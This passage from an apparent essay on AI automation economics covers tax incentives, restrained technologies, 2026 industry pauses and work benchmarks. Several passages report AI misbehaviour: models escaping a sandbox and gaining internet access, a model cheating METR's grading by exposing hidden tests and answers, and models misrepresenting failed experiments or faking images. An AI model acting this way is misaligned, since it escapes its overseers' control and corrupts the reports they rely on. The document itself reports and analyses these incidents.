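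Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, answers the essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. He also complains that the claim narrows as the essay goes on. At first it is that technologies appear almost as soon as they are possible, but later it covers only those with quick and overwhelming advantages. If people don't pursue a technology, a determinist can always say that its advantages weren't overwhelming enough. This is a fair criticism, although one can avoid the problem by estimating the advantage before looking at what people did.

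Even when a technology arrives, its form may depend on who had influence at the time. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which could have burned gas but use electric motors because the power industry swayed consumers decades ago. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit instead argues in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity may get better at acting together, which would make past failures to control technology a poor guide to the future.

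Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation can delay a technology, but delay matters more than they suggest. To an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, a dollar received ten years from now is worth about 39 cents today. A long enough expected delay can therefore make a project unprofitable now, even if everyone agrees that somebody will eventually finish it.

### How taxes affect what pays

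Whether a machine is cheaper than a person depends partly on how the government taxes each. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated effective tax rates, which are the rates after deductions and allowances. The rate on labour in the United States was 25.5–33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reforms. About half of this fall came from allowances that let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. The most generous of these began to phase out in 2023, but Congress restored it in full in 2025.

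Suppose a cashier costs a shop $40,000 a year and takes home $29,800 after tax at 25.5%. A self-checkout machine that does the same work costs $38,000, so the shop saves $2,000 by switching. If the tax on labour were 18.2%, the shop could give the cashier the same take-home pay for about $36,400, which is less than the machine costs, so the higher tax is the only reason to automate this job.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% for labour and 27% for capital. Adopting them would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.0%. If Congress kept the existing rates, the best tax on automation would be about 10%, so companies would automate a task only if doing so cut their costs by more than 10%. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this reasoning ignores the useful work cashiers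 can do after they leave the tills. That is a reason to doubt that the extra automation is harmful, but the tax code would still encourage it.

These reforms would mostly affect tasks where people and machines cost nearly the same. If the self-checkout machine cost $4,000 instead of $38,000, the shop would buy it under either set of taxes. Builders of AGI are hoping for savings of that size, so ordinary tax reform would probably delay some purchases without removing the incentive. Tax reform might influence research more. In a version of their model where work on automation takes the place of inventions that would help workers more, Acemoglu and colleagues find a case for steering research as well as purchases.

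### Replacing people or helping them

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that there is too much incentive to build machines that imitate people and too little to build machines that assist them. He names the problem after Turing's test, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Researchers like to aim for imitation because human performance is an obvious standard to measure against. Managers like it because wages are often their largest cost, and putting a machine into an existing process is easier than redesigning the process or finding new customers. Governments add to the incentive by taxing labour more heavily than capital.

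Brynjolfsson considers it a trap because workers whom a machine can replace lose bargaining power, while workers whom it assists can still demand a share of what they produce. He also thinks assistance creates more value in the end. If a machine had automated everything the ancient Greeks did for a living, they would have had plenty of pottery and free time, but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

Barnett and colleagues reply with an example. A person using a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a robot can clean it alone, and a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that machines which replace people will be more competitive in the long run, whatever companies sell in the meantime. Drago expects there will also be a market for tools that keep workers competitive, because people who fear for their jobs will pay for them. But he thinks this market has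 to develop soon, because people who have already lost their wages can't buy much.

Brynjolfsson's argument does little to weaken the forecast that companies will try to build AGI. He expects them to favour replacing workers, and disagrees with Mechanize mainly about whether that is inevitable or good. Machines that assist workers are also hard to separate in practice from machines that replace them. A machine that helps a lawyer draft documents can replace a lawyer if it makes few enough mistakes, and the developer may not need to change anything. A company that set out only to build better assistants could therefore end up with most of what it needs to replace people.

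### Profitable technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists valuable technologies that people have pursued slowly or not at all because of worries about safety or ethics. She concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". How closely each case resembles AGI depends partly on whether somebody could have profited quickly, whether a good substitute was available, and whether every country that mattered held back.

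| Grace's case | What happened | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical trials | American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s | Weakly. Most of the deaths are in poor countries, where a vaccine would earn little |
| Nuclear power | Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive | Partly. Inspectors can easily find the plants, but coal and gas were good substitutes |
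| Fracking | France banned it while American companies expanded it | No. Restraint was only local |
| Genetically modified food | European countries restricted it while farmers in the Americas adopted it | No, for the same reason |
| Gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population | Researchers have kept them in the laboratory | Weakly. They would be hard to sell |
| Early genetic engineering | Biologists halted some experiments in 1974, then resumed under safety rules | Yes for a pause, but the work soon became an industry |
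| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Treaties limit them, but nine countries have nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union kept a secret biological programme | Yes for rivalry between states, and the record is mixed |
| Cloning people and editing embryos | Almost every country has refrained, and China jailed a scientist who edited embryos | Partly. Restraint was worldwide, but any advantage would take decades to appear |
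| New recreational drugs | Legal companies stay away, but illegal chemists keep inventing them | Partly. The profits are quick, and the bans leak |
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | Scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments | Weakly. Nobody can charge for a cooler climate |
| Research on people | Ethics rules slow down even harmless surveys | Weakly. The work goes ahead, only more slowly |

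Geoengineering has the largest reward in the table. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at $1–10 billion. But the benefit would be spread over billions of people, so it is unclear who could collect the value, and AI Impacts calls this kind of uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt its own examples. AI companies can charge their customers directly. The cases therefore show that people can resist a large benefit to society, which is easier than resisting a large profit.

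Mechanize's examples have a weakness too. Barnett and colleagues mention the printing press, textile machinery smuggled out of Britain, and encryption software that spread over the internet despite American export controls. All of these were fairly cheap to copy. Training a leading AI model takes a large data centre full of chips that only a few companies can make, so in this respect it looks more like nuclear power. AI Impacts agrees that large, easily tracked facilities would make nuclear power a better guide, but warns that outsiders may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop a finished technology from spreading.

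Nuclear power also shows how restrictions on use can slow development. Plants had been getting cheaper by a constant fraction with each doubling of capacity. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced construction, and builders learned more slowly. AI developers pay for new models partly with income from old ones, so a ban on selling the most capable systems would reduce funding for research even if the research stayed legal.

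Grace also gives an example of a delay that nobody intended. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. The delay shows that a big reward does not attract effort until people recognise it. Failure to recognise the reward is no longer likely to delay AI, which already attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

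### Reasons to build AGI besides selling it

Many researchers worked on AI long before it made money. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* describes a field whose researchers were, until recently, motivated largely by curiosity about intelligence and how to create it. Grace, who wants AI slowed down, still calls working out how to make minds from mathematics an "incredibly deep and interesting intellectual project".

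Governments have other motives. Aguirre says they talk publicly about scientific and economic leadership. But he thinks military and intelligence leaders are privately asking how to get AGI first, because they fear that the first country to have it could gain an advantage nobody else could overcome. A government with this fear would keep funding AGI even if it never earned anything, and so might a company whose leaders want to decide how the world uses it.

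Without commercial demand, some of the research would continue, but probably on a much smaller scale. Drago points out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with donors who promised $1 billion and expected no return. It received only about $130 million in donations, and in 2019 it set up a profit-making arm because it needed far more. Curiosity and charity were enough to support the early work, but they could not have covered the roughly $500 billion that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest in 2026.

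Governments could afford such sums. AI Impacts puts world military spending at around $2 trillion a year, so matching the three companies' spending would take about a quarter of that. But governments have rarely spent so much on one technology. The Apollo programme cost roughly $300 billion in today's money over 13 years, or about $23 billion a year. It ended soon after the United States won the race, and nobody returned to the Moon's surface for more than fifty years.

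A military programme would also have different aims. Generals want systems that can find targets, break into computers and design weapons, and have less use for one that can do a company's accounts or look after a hospital patient. Without customers, research might still produce very powerful AI, but there would be less reason to make it do most economically valuable work. Rivalry between countries therefore matters most as an addition to commercial demand, because it makes governments reluctant to restrain companies already building AGI for profit.

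### Slowing down in 2026

Competition does not make all restraint impossible, since OpenAI, a leading company, paused training its models twice in 2026. In July it disclosed that models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In August it found that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules.

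OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much compute as the activity it monitored. The company released Astra 16 days after the announcement.

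The second pause came in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the dates as September 20 to October 1. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that by late October the company had resumed training its most advanced models without internet access.

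The pauses lasted about 25 days in total. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by 14 points a year, so even if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped, it would have fallen only about one point behind. This is good evidence that a company can pause briefly after a frightening accident without falling far behind. No company has tried stopping for a year, which would put it about 14 points behind.

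Between the two pauses, the heads of the leading companies said they wanted to slow down. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to pace its development of new models. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know they only wanted favourable regulation or to influence the election.

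Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead over those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China, allows, because otherwise the Chinese projects would pull ahead. For example, if American companies led by nine months and halved their pace while Chinese companies kept up the old pace, the lead would last 18 months. Two months after the essay, Anthropic still went ahead with its record share sale, which helps to pay for its computing commitments.

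Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several companies, that mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to make them possible.

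The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also do not oppose asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If they are right about the law, American companies that want to slow down can either do it alone and risk losing customers to their rivals, or persuade the government to impose the same rules on everyone. OpenAI has said it will work with Congress on mandatory safety rules and has backed four state bills in California. A national law would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of being cautious within the United States, but Chinese companies could still carry on.

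## Measuring how much paid work machines can do now

How much a slowdown would delay depends partly on how much paid work machines can already do. Researchers have tried to measure this in several ways, and their results are hard to reconcile. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on one test of professional work and 16% on another. The measures below are ordered roughly from least to most like an actual job.

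### Exposure scores

The early estimates were based on judgments about tasks rather than tests of machines doing them. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in about a thousand occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 labeled a task "exposed" if they judged that a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality.

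"GPTs are GPTs" (2023) estimated that about 15% of American workers' tasks were exposed to a language model alone, meaning that the model could cut the time they took by at least half without lowering quality. With software built around the model, the share rose to 47–56%. About 19% of workers were in occupations where at least half the tasks were exposed.

These figures estimate how much work AI could speed up, though people often quoted them as the share of jobs it could take. A lawyer who drafts twice as fast with AI still does the drafting. The higher estimate also depended on software that mostly did not exist in 2023. Exposure scores are a reasonable guide to where AI might be useful, and for a year or two there was little other evidence. But finding out whether a machine can do a task requires giving it the task and checking the result.

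### GDPval

In September 2025, OpenAI used a test called GDPval to measure how much paid work machines could do. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and chose the occupations in each that earn the most in total, as long as at least 60% of their tasks were digital. Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each of the 44 occupations, 1,320 in all.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a client. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into one report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Experts compare the machine's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

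By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, which people usually report as a score of 74%. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% and score 57%. So the graders preferred the machine's work overall, at least on tasks of this kind.

The tasks are unusually well defined, though. Everything the machine needs either comes with the prompt or can be looked up, and the machine submits its work once, without asking questions or receiving comments. A few tasks have also become easier since they were written. One asks for an analysis of what to expect from the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a machine with web access can now look up what happened.

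OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), even though its president was welcoming reporters to the AGI era. OpenAI instead published results on other tests, including several in which the model operates ordinary software. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises "professional outputs that match industry standards" from the next version, but this is not a substitute for a score.

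Other organisations still use GDPval and tests derived from it. Artificial Analysis runs a version in which an AI judge compares machines' answers with one another. This version can rank the machines but can't measure how often any of them matches a professional, because it leaves out the professionals' work.

### METR's task lengths

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times experts on a set of software tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds four times out of five.

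A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be very different. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures cited in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. For GPT-5 to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the tasks have to be about five and a half times shorter.

Many employers would want better than 80%. METR's curve has a standard S shape, so the two published points are enough to work out the rest of it:

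success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (minutes ÷ 137)^0.81)

| Success rate required | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | under 4 minutes |
| 99% | about half a minute |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and the real curve may have a different shape at such short lengths. But they show why a model that can do two-hour tasks may not be able to replace two hours of anyone's work. By the same formula, GPT-5 would complete about 27% of tasks that take a person eight hours. A programmer could find that very useful, but it could be useless to anyone who can't quickly see which attempts worked.

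Newer models have much longer horizons, but METR can no longer measure them precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test contains few very long tasks and that the human completion times for these are guessed more often than those for shorter tasks. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low.

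Cheating also makes capabilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. In one task the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

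### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, collected them from 358 freelancers on the hiring website Upwork. They reviewed 550 projects and kept 240. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

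The average project in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633. A few large projects raise these averages, and half of the projects took less than 11.5 hours and cost less than $200. Three evaluators compare the machine's files with the freelancer's. The machine passes if a majority think that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

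When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best system passed only 2.5% of projects. Many failures were obvious, such as truncated videos, missing files, or a house that changed shape from one picture to the next. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 the best system, Claude Fable 5, passed 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%. With 240 projects, chance could move Fable 5's result by about five percentage points in either direction.

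Some of the improvement came from better test conditions. In the original tests, each system had an hour and a budget of $30 per project. The later models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety also allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 per project and the other two $50. But better conditions can't explain all of the improvement, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the researchers had extended the time limit and installed more software.

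The researchers also found that METR's approach didn't work here, because models were no more likely to fail on projects that had taken people longer. The models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's task lengths may therefore be a poor guide to work outside software.

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It excludes physical work, work that requires talking to the client (such as tutoring), and projects whose results take a long time to judge. Because evaluators must be able to see or hear the result, much of the remaining work is design, video and audio. Models have generally been weaker at these than at writing, so the index may underestimate how much ordinary office work they can do.

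### GDPx

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, released GDPx in November 2026. The GDPx site lists 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, finance and software engineering. Fourteen specialised companies helped to write the tasks.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) didn't choose the fields in *GDPx* by their share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the few industries that can profit most from the best models, so they left out government, real estate and insurance. This makes *GDPx* more useful to an investor than to someone who wants to know how much of all paid work machines can do.

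Claude Opus 5.5 had the best GDPx score at launch, 12%. Less than four weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

These scores are low partly by design. SemiAnalysis wanted tasks that current models would usually fail, so that the test would still be useful for comparing future ones. Because the test favors hard tasks, it can't show what share of a lawyer's ordinary week a machine could handle.

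Refusals also lower the scores. Safety restrictions stop some models from attempting certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), so SemiAnalysis publishes a second ranking without those fields. The full ranking can suit a user such as a hospital laboratory, which gets nothing from a refusal, while the second can suit someone comparing what models are able to do, since a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

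### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, which compiles the capability index, tried to automate its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and investigating data centres. Each model received about as much context as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

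Epoch AI graded the models' work against the standards it applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the finished report might easily have believed it.

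Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts.

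This test comes closer to a real job than any of the others, but 11 tasks from one small research organisation can't represent the whole economy. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that work. If a test drops each task once machines can do it, its score will understate how much work they have taken over.

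### Why the same model gets such different scores

| Model | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 71% on GDPval | 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Half of software tasks that take about 12 hours | 4.2% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% in Epoch AI's test | 16.4% on GDPx |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% in Epoch AI's test | 19.3% on GDPx |

The models are the same across the table's columns (although GPT-5.2 ran at a higher effort setting on GDPval), but their scores and even their order change. For example, Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at Epoch AI's work, but behind it on GDPx.

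Part of the difference comes from how much the machine has to find out for itself. In the contract economy, a drafting test would probably give the machine a list of agreed terms to turn into a contract. A real drafter may have to work out which of three emails contains the final price, and remember that this client refuses a certain clause. A machine that writes an excellent contract from the list could still write a useless one from the emails. Brand and Burnham describe another test, APEX-Agents, which is designed to reproduce some of this mess. The machine gets folders full of duplicates and files from unrelated projects, and has to use them to do work from investment banking, consulting and law. In February 2026 the best model scored 30%, although the tasks take people only about two hours.

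Most of these tests also ask for a single finished product. At work, people show a draft to a colleague, discover that they have misunderstood the request, and try again. Leaving out this feedback and revision makes the tests easier in one way, because the client never changes the brief. But it can also understate what a machine could do with help. A freelancer's ring design might have gone through several rounds of comments, and Fable 5's might have been acceptable after one.

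Measured pass rates also depend on the grader. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about the overall pass rate of older models. It then passed GPT-5.5, a newer model, on 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the 6.3% that human evaluators passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. To notice this, the judge would have had to inspect the 3D file, and today's models are still poor at operating the software needed to do that. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a lenient grader can be useful for tracking progress even when it greatly overstates how much work machines can do.

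A machine's score can depend more on whether partial success counts than on anything else. Suppose a machine does ten tasks, each with 20 requirements, and meets 13 requirements in every task. It scores 65% if the grader counts requirements and zero if the grader counts finished tasks. A second machine that completes six tasks, meets half the requirements in a seventh and meets none in the rest would also score 65% by requirements, but 60% by finished tasks. GDPx normally gives no partial credit in law and finance, and at launch nearly every model scored exactly zero in both.

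The software around the model can change the result too. EconoTimes reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that let it carry its earlier reasoning forward. The two runs also used different effort settings. An employer would use whichever set-up works best, so a low score may only reflect the testers' choice of a poor one.

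### Turning scores into a share of paid work

None of these scores is a share of paid work, but we can use them to make a rough estimate.

1. List the work people did for pay in a base year, and divide the wage bill among a few kinds of work that roughly match the available tests.
2. Set one pass standard for all of it, such as work that an employer would accept without having a person redo any part.
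3. For each kind of work, take a low and a high pass rate from the tests that resemble it most.
4. For work that nobody has tested, use zero as the low rate. For the high rate, take the closest tested work and apply a discount, and say how large the discount is.
5. Multiply each rate by its share of wages, add up the results, and report both ends of the range.

For physical work, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks results on five tests of robot control. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November 2026. But robots are still slow, and these tasks are much simpler than a roofer's or a nurse's, so the example below counts only a tenth of the 43%.

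The shares of wages and the discounts in the table are invented. The other pass rates come from the tests.

| Kind of work | Share of wages | Low pass rate | High pass rate | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained work at a computer | 20% | 16% (Remote Labor Index) | 74% (GDPval) | 3.2–14.8% |
| Computer work that depends on context | 25% | 0% (Epoch AI) | 19% (GDPx) | 0–4.8% |
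| Work with people in person | 25% | 0% | 9.5% (half the rate above) | 0–2.4% |
| Physical work | 30% | 0% | 4.3% (a tenth of the robot score) | 0–1.3% |
| Total | 100% | | | 3–23% |

The high end is too high to the extent that graders may prefer a machine's report that an employer would still want to correct. But the GDPval score is from February 2026, and models have improved since, so the high end may also be too low for today's models. Raising the score from 74% to 90% adds only about three percentage points to the total, because self-contained computer work makes up a fifth of wages in this example. If that work made up 40% of wages and context-dependent work only 5%, the range would be 6–34% with the original 74% score.

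Changing the pass standard has a larger effect. Treating Fable 5.2's 82% in Epoch AI's test as a share of finished work would put 82% in the second row and 41% in the third. The high estimate would rise from 23% to 47%, even though the model failed all of Epoch AI's tasks.

### Whether any score settles the charter's threshold

The tests measure one kind of autonomy required by OpenAI's charter, since the machines work without help once they have the brief. But the charter also requires machines to outperform people, and several of the tests count a tie with a professional as a success. When ties don't count, GPT-5.2 Pro's score on GDPval falls from 74% to 60%.

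A bigger problem is that the benchmarks cover only computer work. In the example, computer work accounts for 45% of wages, so a machine that did all of it perfectly would still fall short of half. If "economically valuable work" includes nursing and roofing, a perfect score on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index or GDPx would not show that a machine had passed the threshold.

Excluding physical and in-person work also leaves the answer uncertain. The low estimate becomes 7% of the remaining wages and the high estimate 43%. If the GDPval rate is 90% instead of 74%, the high estimate rises to 51%, just over the threshold.

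## Working out when it pays to hand a complex task to a machine

A task that a machine can do well may still be cheaper to leave with a person. In the contract economy, the machine drafted unusual contracts as well as people did, but its drafts took so long to check that firms kept people to write those contracts. For any task, an employer can compare the cost of using the machine and checking its work with the cost of having a person do it.

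### The cost rule

It pays to automate a task when

running cost + set-up cost per use + verification cost + expected cost of errors < cost of the worker

The running cost is mostly compute. The set-up cost per use is the employer's one-time spending, such as on connecting the machine to company files, divided by the number of times the employer uses the machine. The expected cost of errors is the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of fixing it.

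Suppose a worker costs $60 for a task. A machine costs $5 to run and $15 to check, and one time in ten the worker has to redo the task for $60, which adds $6 on average. The total is $26, so the machine saves $34. If checking costs $50 instead, the total is $61 and the employer should keep the worker. Even at a saving of $34 per task, a machine that costs $20,000 to set up pays for itself only after 589 tasks.

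In this example, an employer should hand over every such task if checking costs less than $49 and none if it costs more. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show that such sudden switches occur generally in delegation when checking is costly. They also find that workers who are bad at spotting errors may sensibly delegate a lot and check very little, which saves them effort but can leave their employers with worse results than before.

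*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar rule to OpenAI's test of professional tasks. GPT-5 alone was 474 times cheaper than the experts. But its work was good enough only 39% of the time, so an expert had to review everything and redo the other 61%. Including the review and rework, using GPT-5 was only 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do the task from the start. Using GPT-4o, an older model that succeeded 12.5% of the time, was about 11% more expensive than having the expert do it.

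These figures imply that review cost about 24% of the expert's price and the model itself only 0.2%. If a model succeeded 74% of the time and review cost the same, the process would cost about half as much as the expert. Even a perfect model would cut the cost only to about a quarter of the expert's price if somebody still reviewed everything. Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that review limits speed too, because review time alone prevents GPT-5 from making the GDPval tasks more than 3.6 times faster.

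The calculation by Patwardhan and colleagues leaves out mistakes that the reviewer misses. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures, or nearly 2% of all the tasks, as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. If each of these mistakes cost $20,000 and nobody caught them, the expected loss would be about $370 per task, close to the average task's value of about $400.

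Employers often don't know what a missed error will cost, but they can calculate the cost at which a tool stops being worth using. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks. It is worth using only if a missed error takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03) to deal with.

### What a study of computer vision found

The best-known attempt to apply a cost rule to a whole economy predates most of today's general models. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, studied visual tasks, such as checking products for defects. They went through the US Labor Department's task lists by hand and found 414 such tasks in American businesses outside farming. They asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker had to be, estimated the cost of an equally accurate vision system, and compared it with five years of pay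 for the same work.

The study's example is a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients have gone bad. Automating the checks would save around $14,000 a year, or about $64,000 over five years at the study's 5% discount rate. The study estimates engineering costs of $1.77 million at the start and $243,000 a year afterwards, or almost $2.9 million over the same period. About 45 such bakeries would have to share one system to cover the engineering alone.

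Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in these businesses, and only 23% of that was worth automating. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share rose to only 49%. It reached 88% if one system could do each task for the entire country. The main obstacle was therefore that most firms were too small to spread the set-up cost over enough work.

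The study considered only systems that replace a person at a task completely. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same research group, also covers partial automation. This is often the cheapest choice because each gain in accuracy costs more than the one before, so a firm can save money by having a machine handle the easy cases and a person the rest. In the follow-up's model, 10.8% of the exposed pay is worth automating when each firm builds its own system, and most of that is partial automation. If the firms in an industry group share systems, the figure is 96.7%.

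General models have since made sharing much easier, and many can interpret photographs without extra training. Svanberg and colleagues had doubted that general models would fully replace specialised ones, partly because firms keep so much data private. They mention a manufacturer that wanted to identify its spare parts from customers' photographs. Today that manufacturer could often just include its catalogue in its request to a general model.

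The 23% figure is therefore best read as a historical one, from a time when nearly every buyer paid engineers to adapt a system. For many tasks, that cost has mostly gone. Running costs are also low. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while two AI agents cost $0.94 and $2.39, though these prices don't account for quality. For much office work, checking and errors are now the largest costs in the rule. The computer vision study had no separate term for checking because it assumed that each system was as accurate as the worker it replaced.

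### Errors that compound

Many people doubt that machines can take over complex work, however cheap they become. One reason is that errors accumulate, which is why the machine that got 99% of steps right completed only 61% of its 50-step jobs.

By the same arithmetic, the number of steps a machine can complete with even odds of success is

steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(share of steps done correctly)

This gives 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to explain how tiny gains on short tests can let a model finish much longer tasks.

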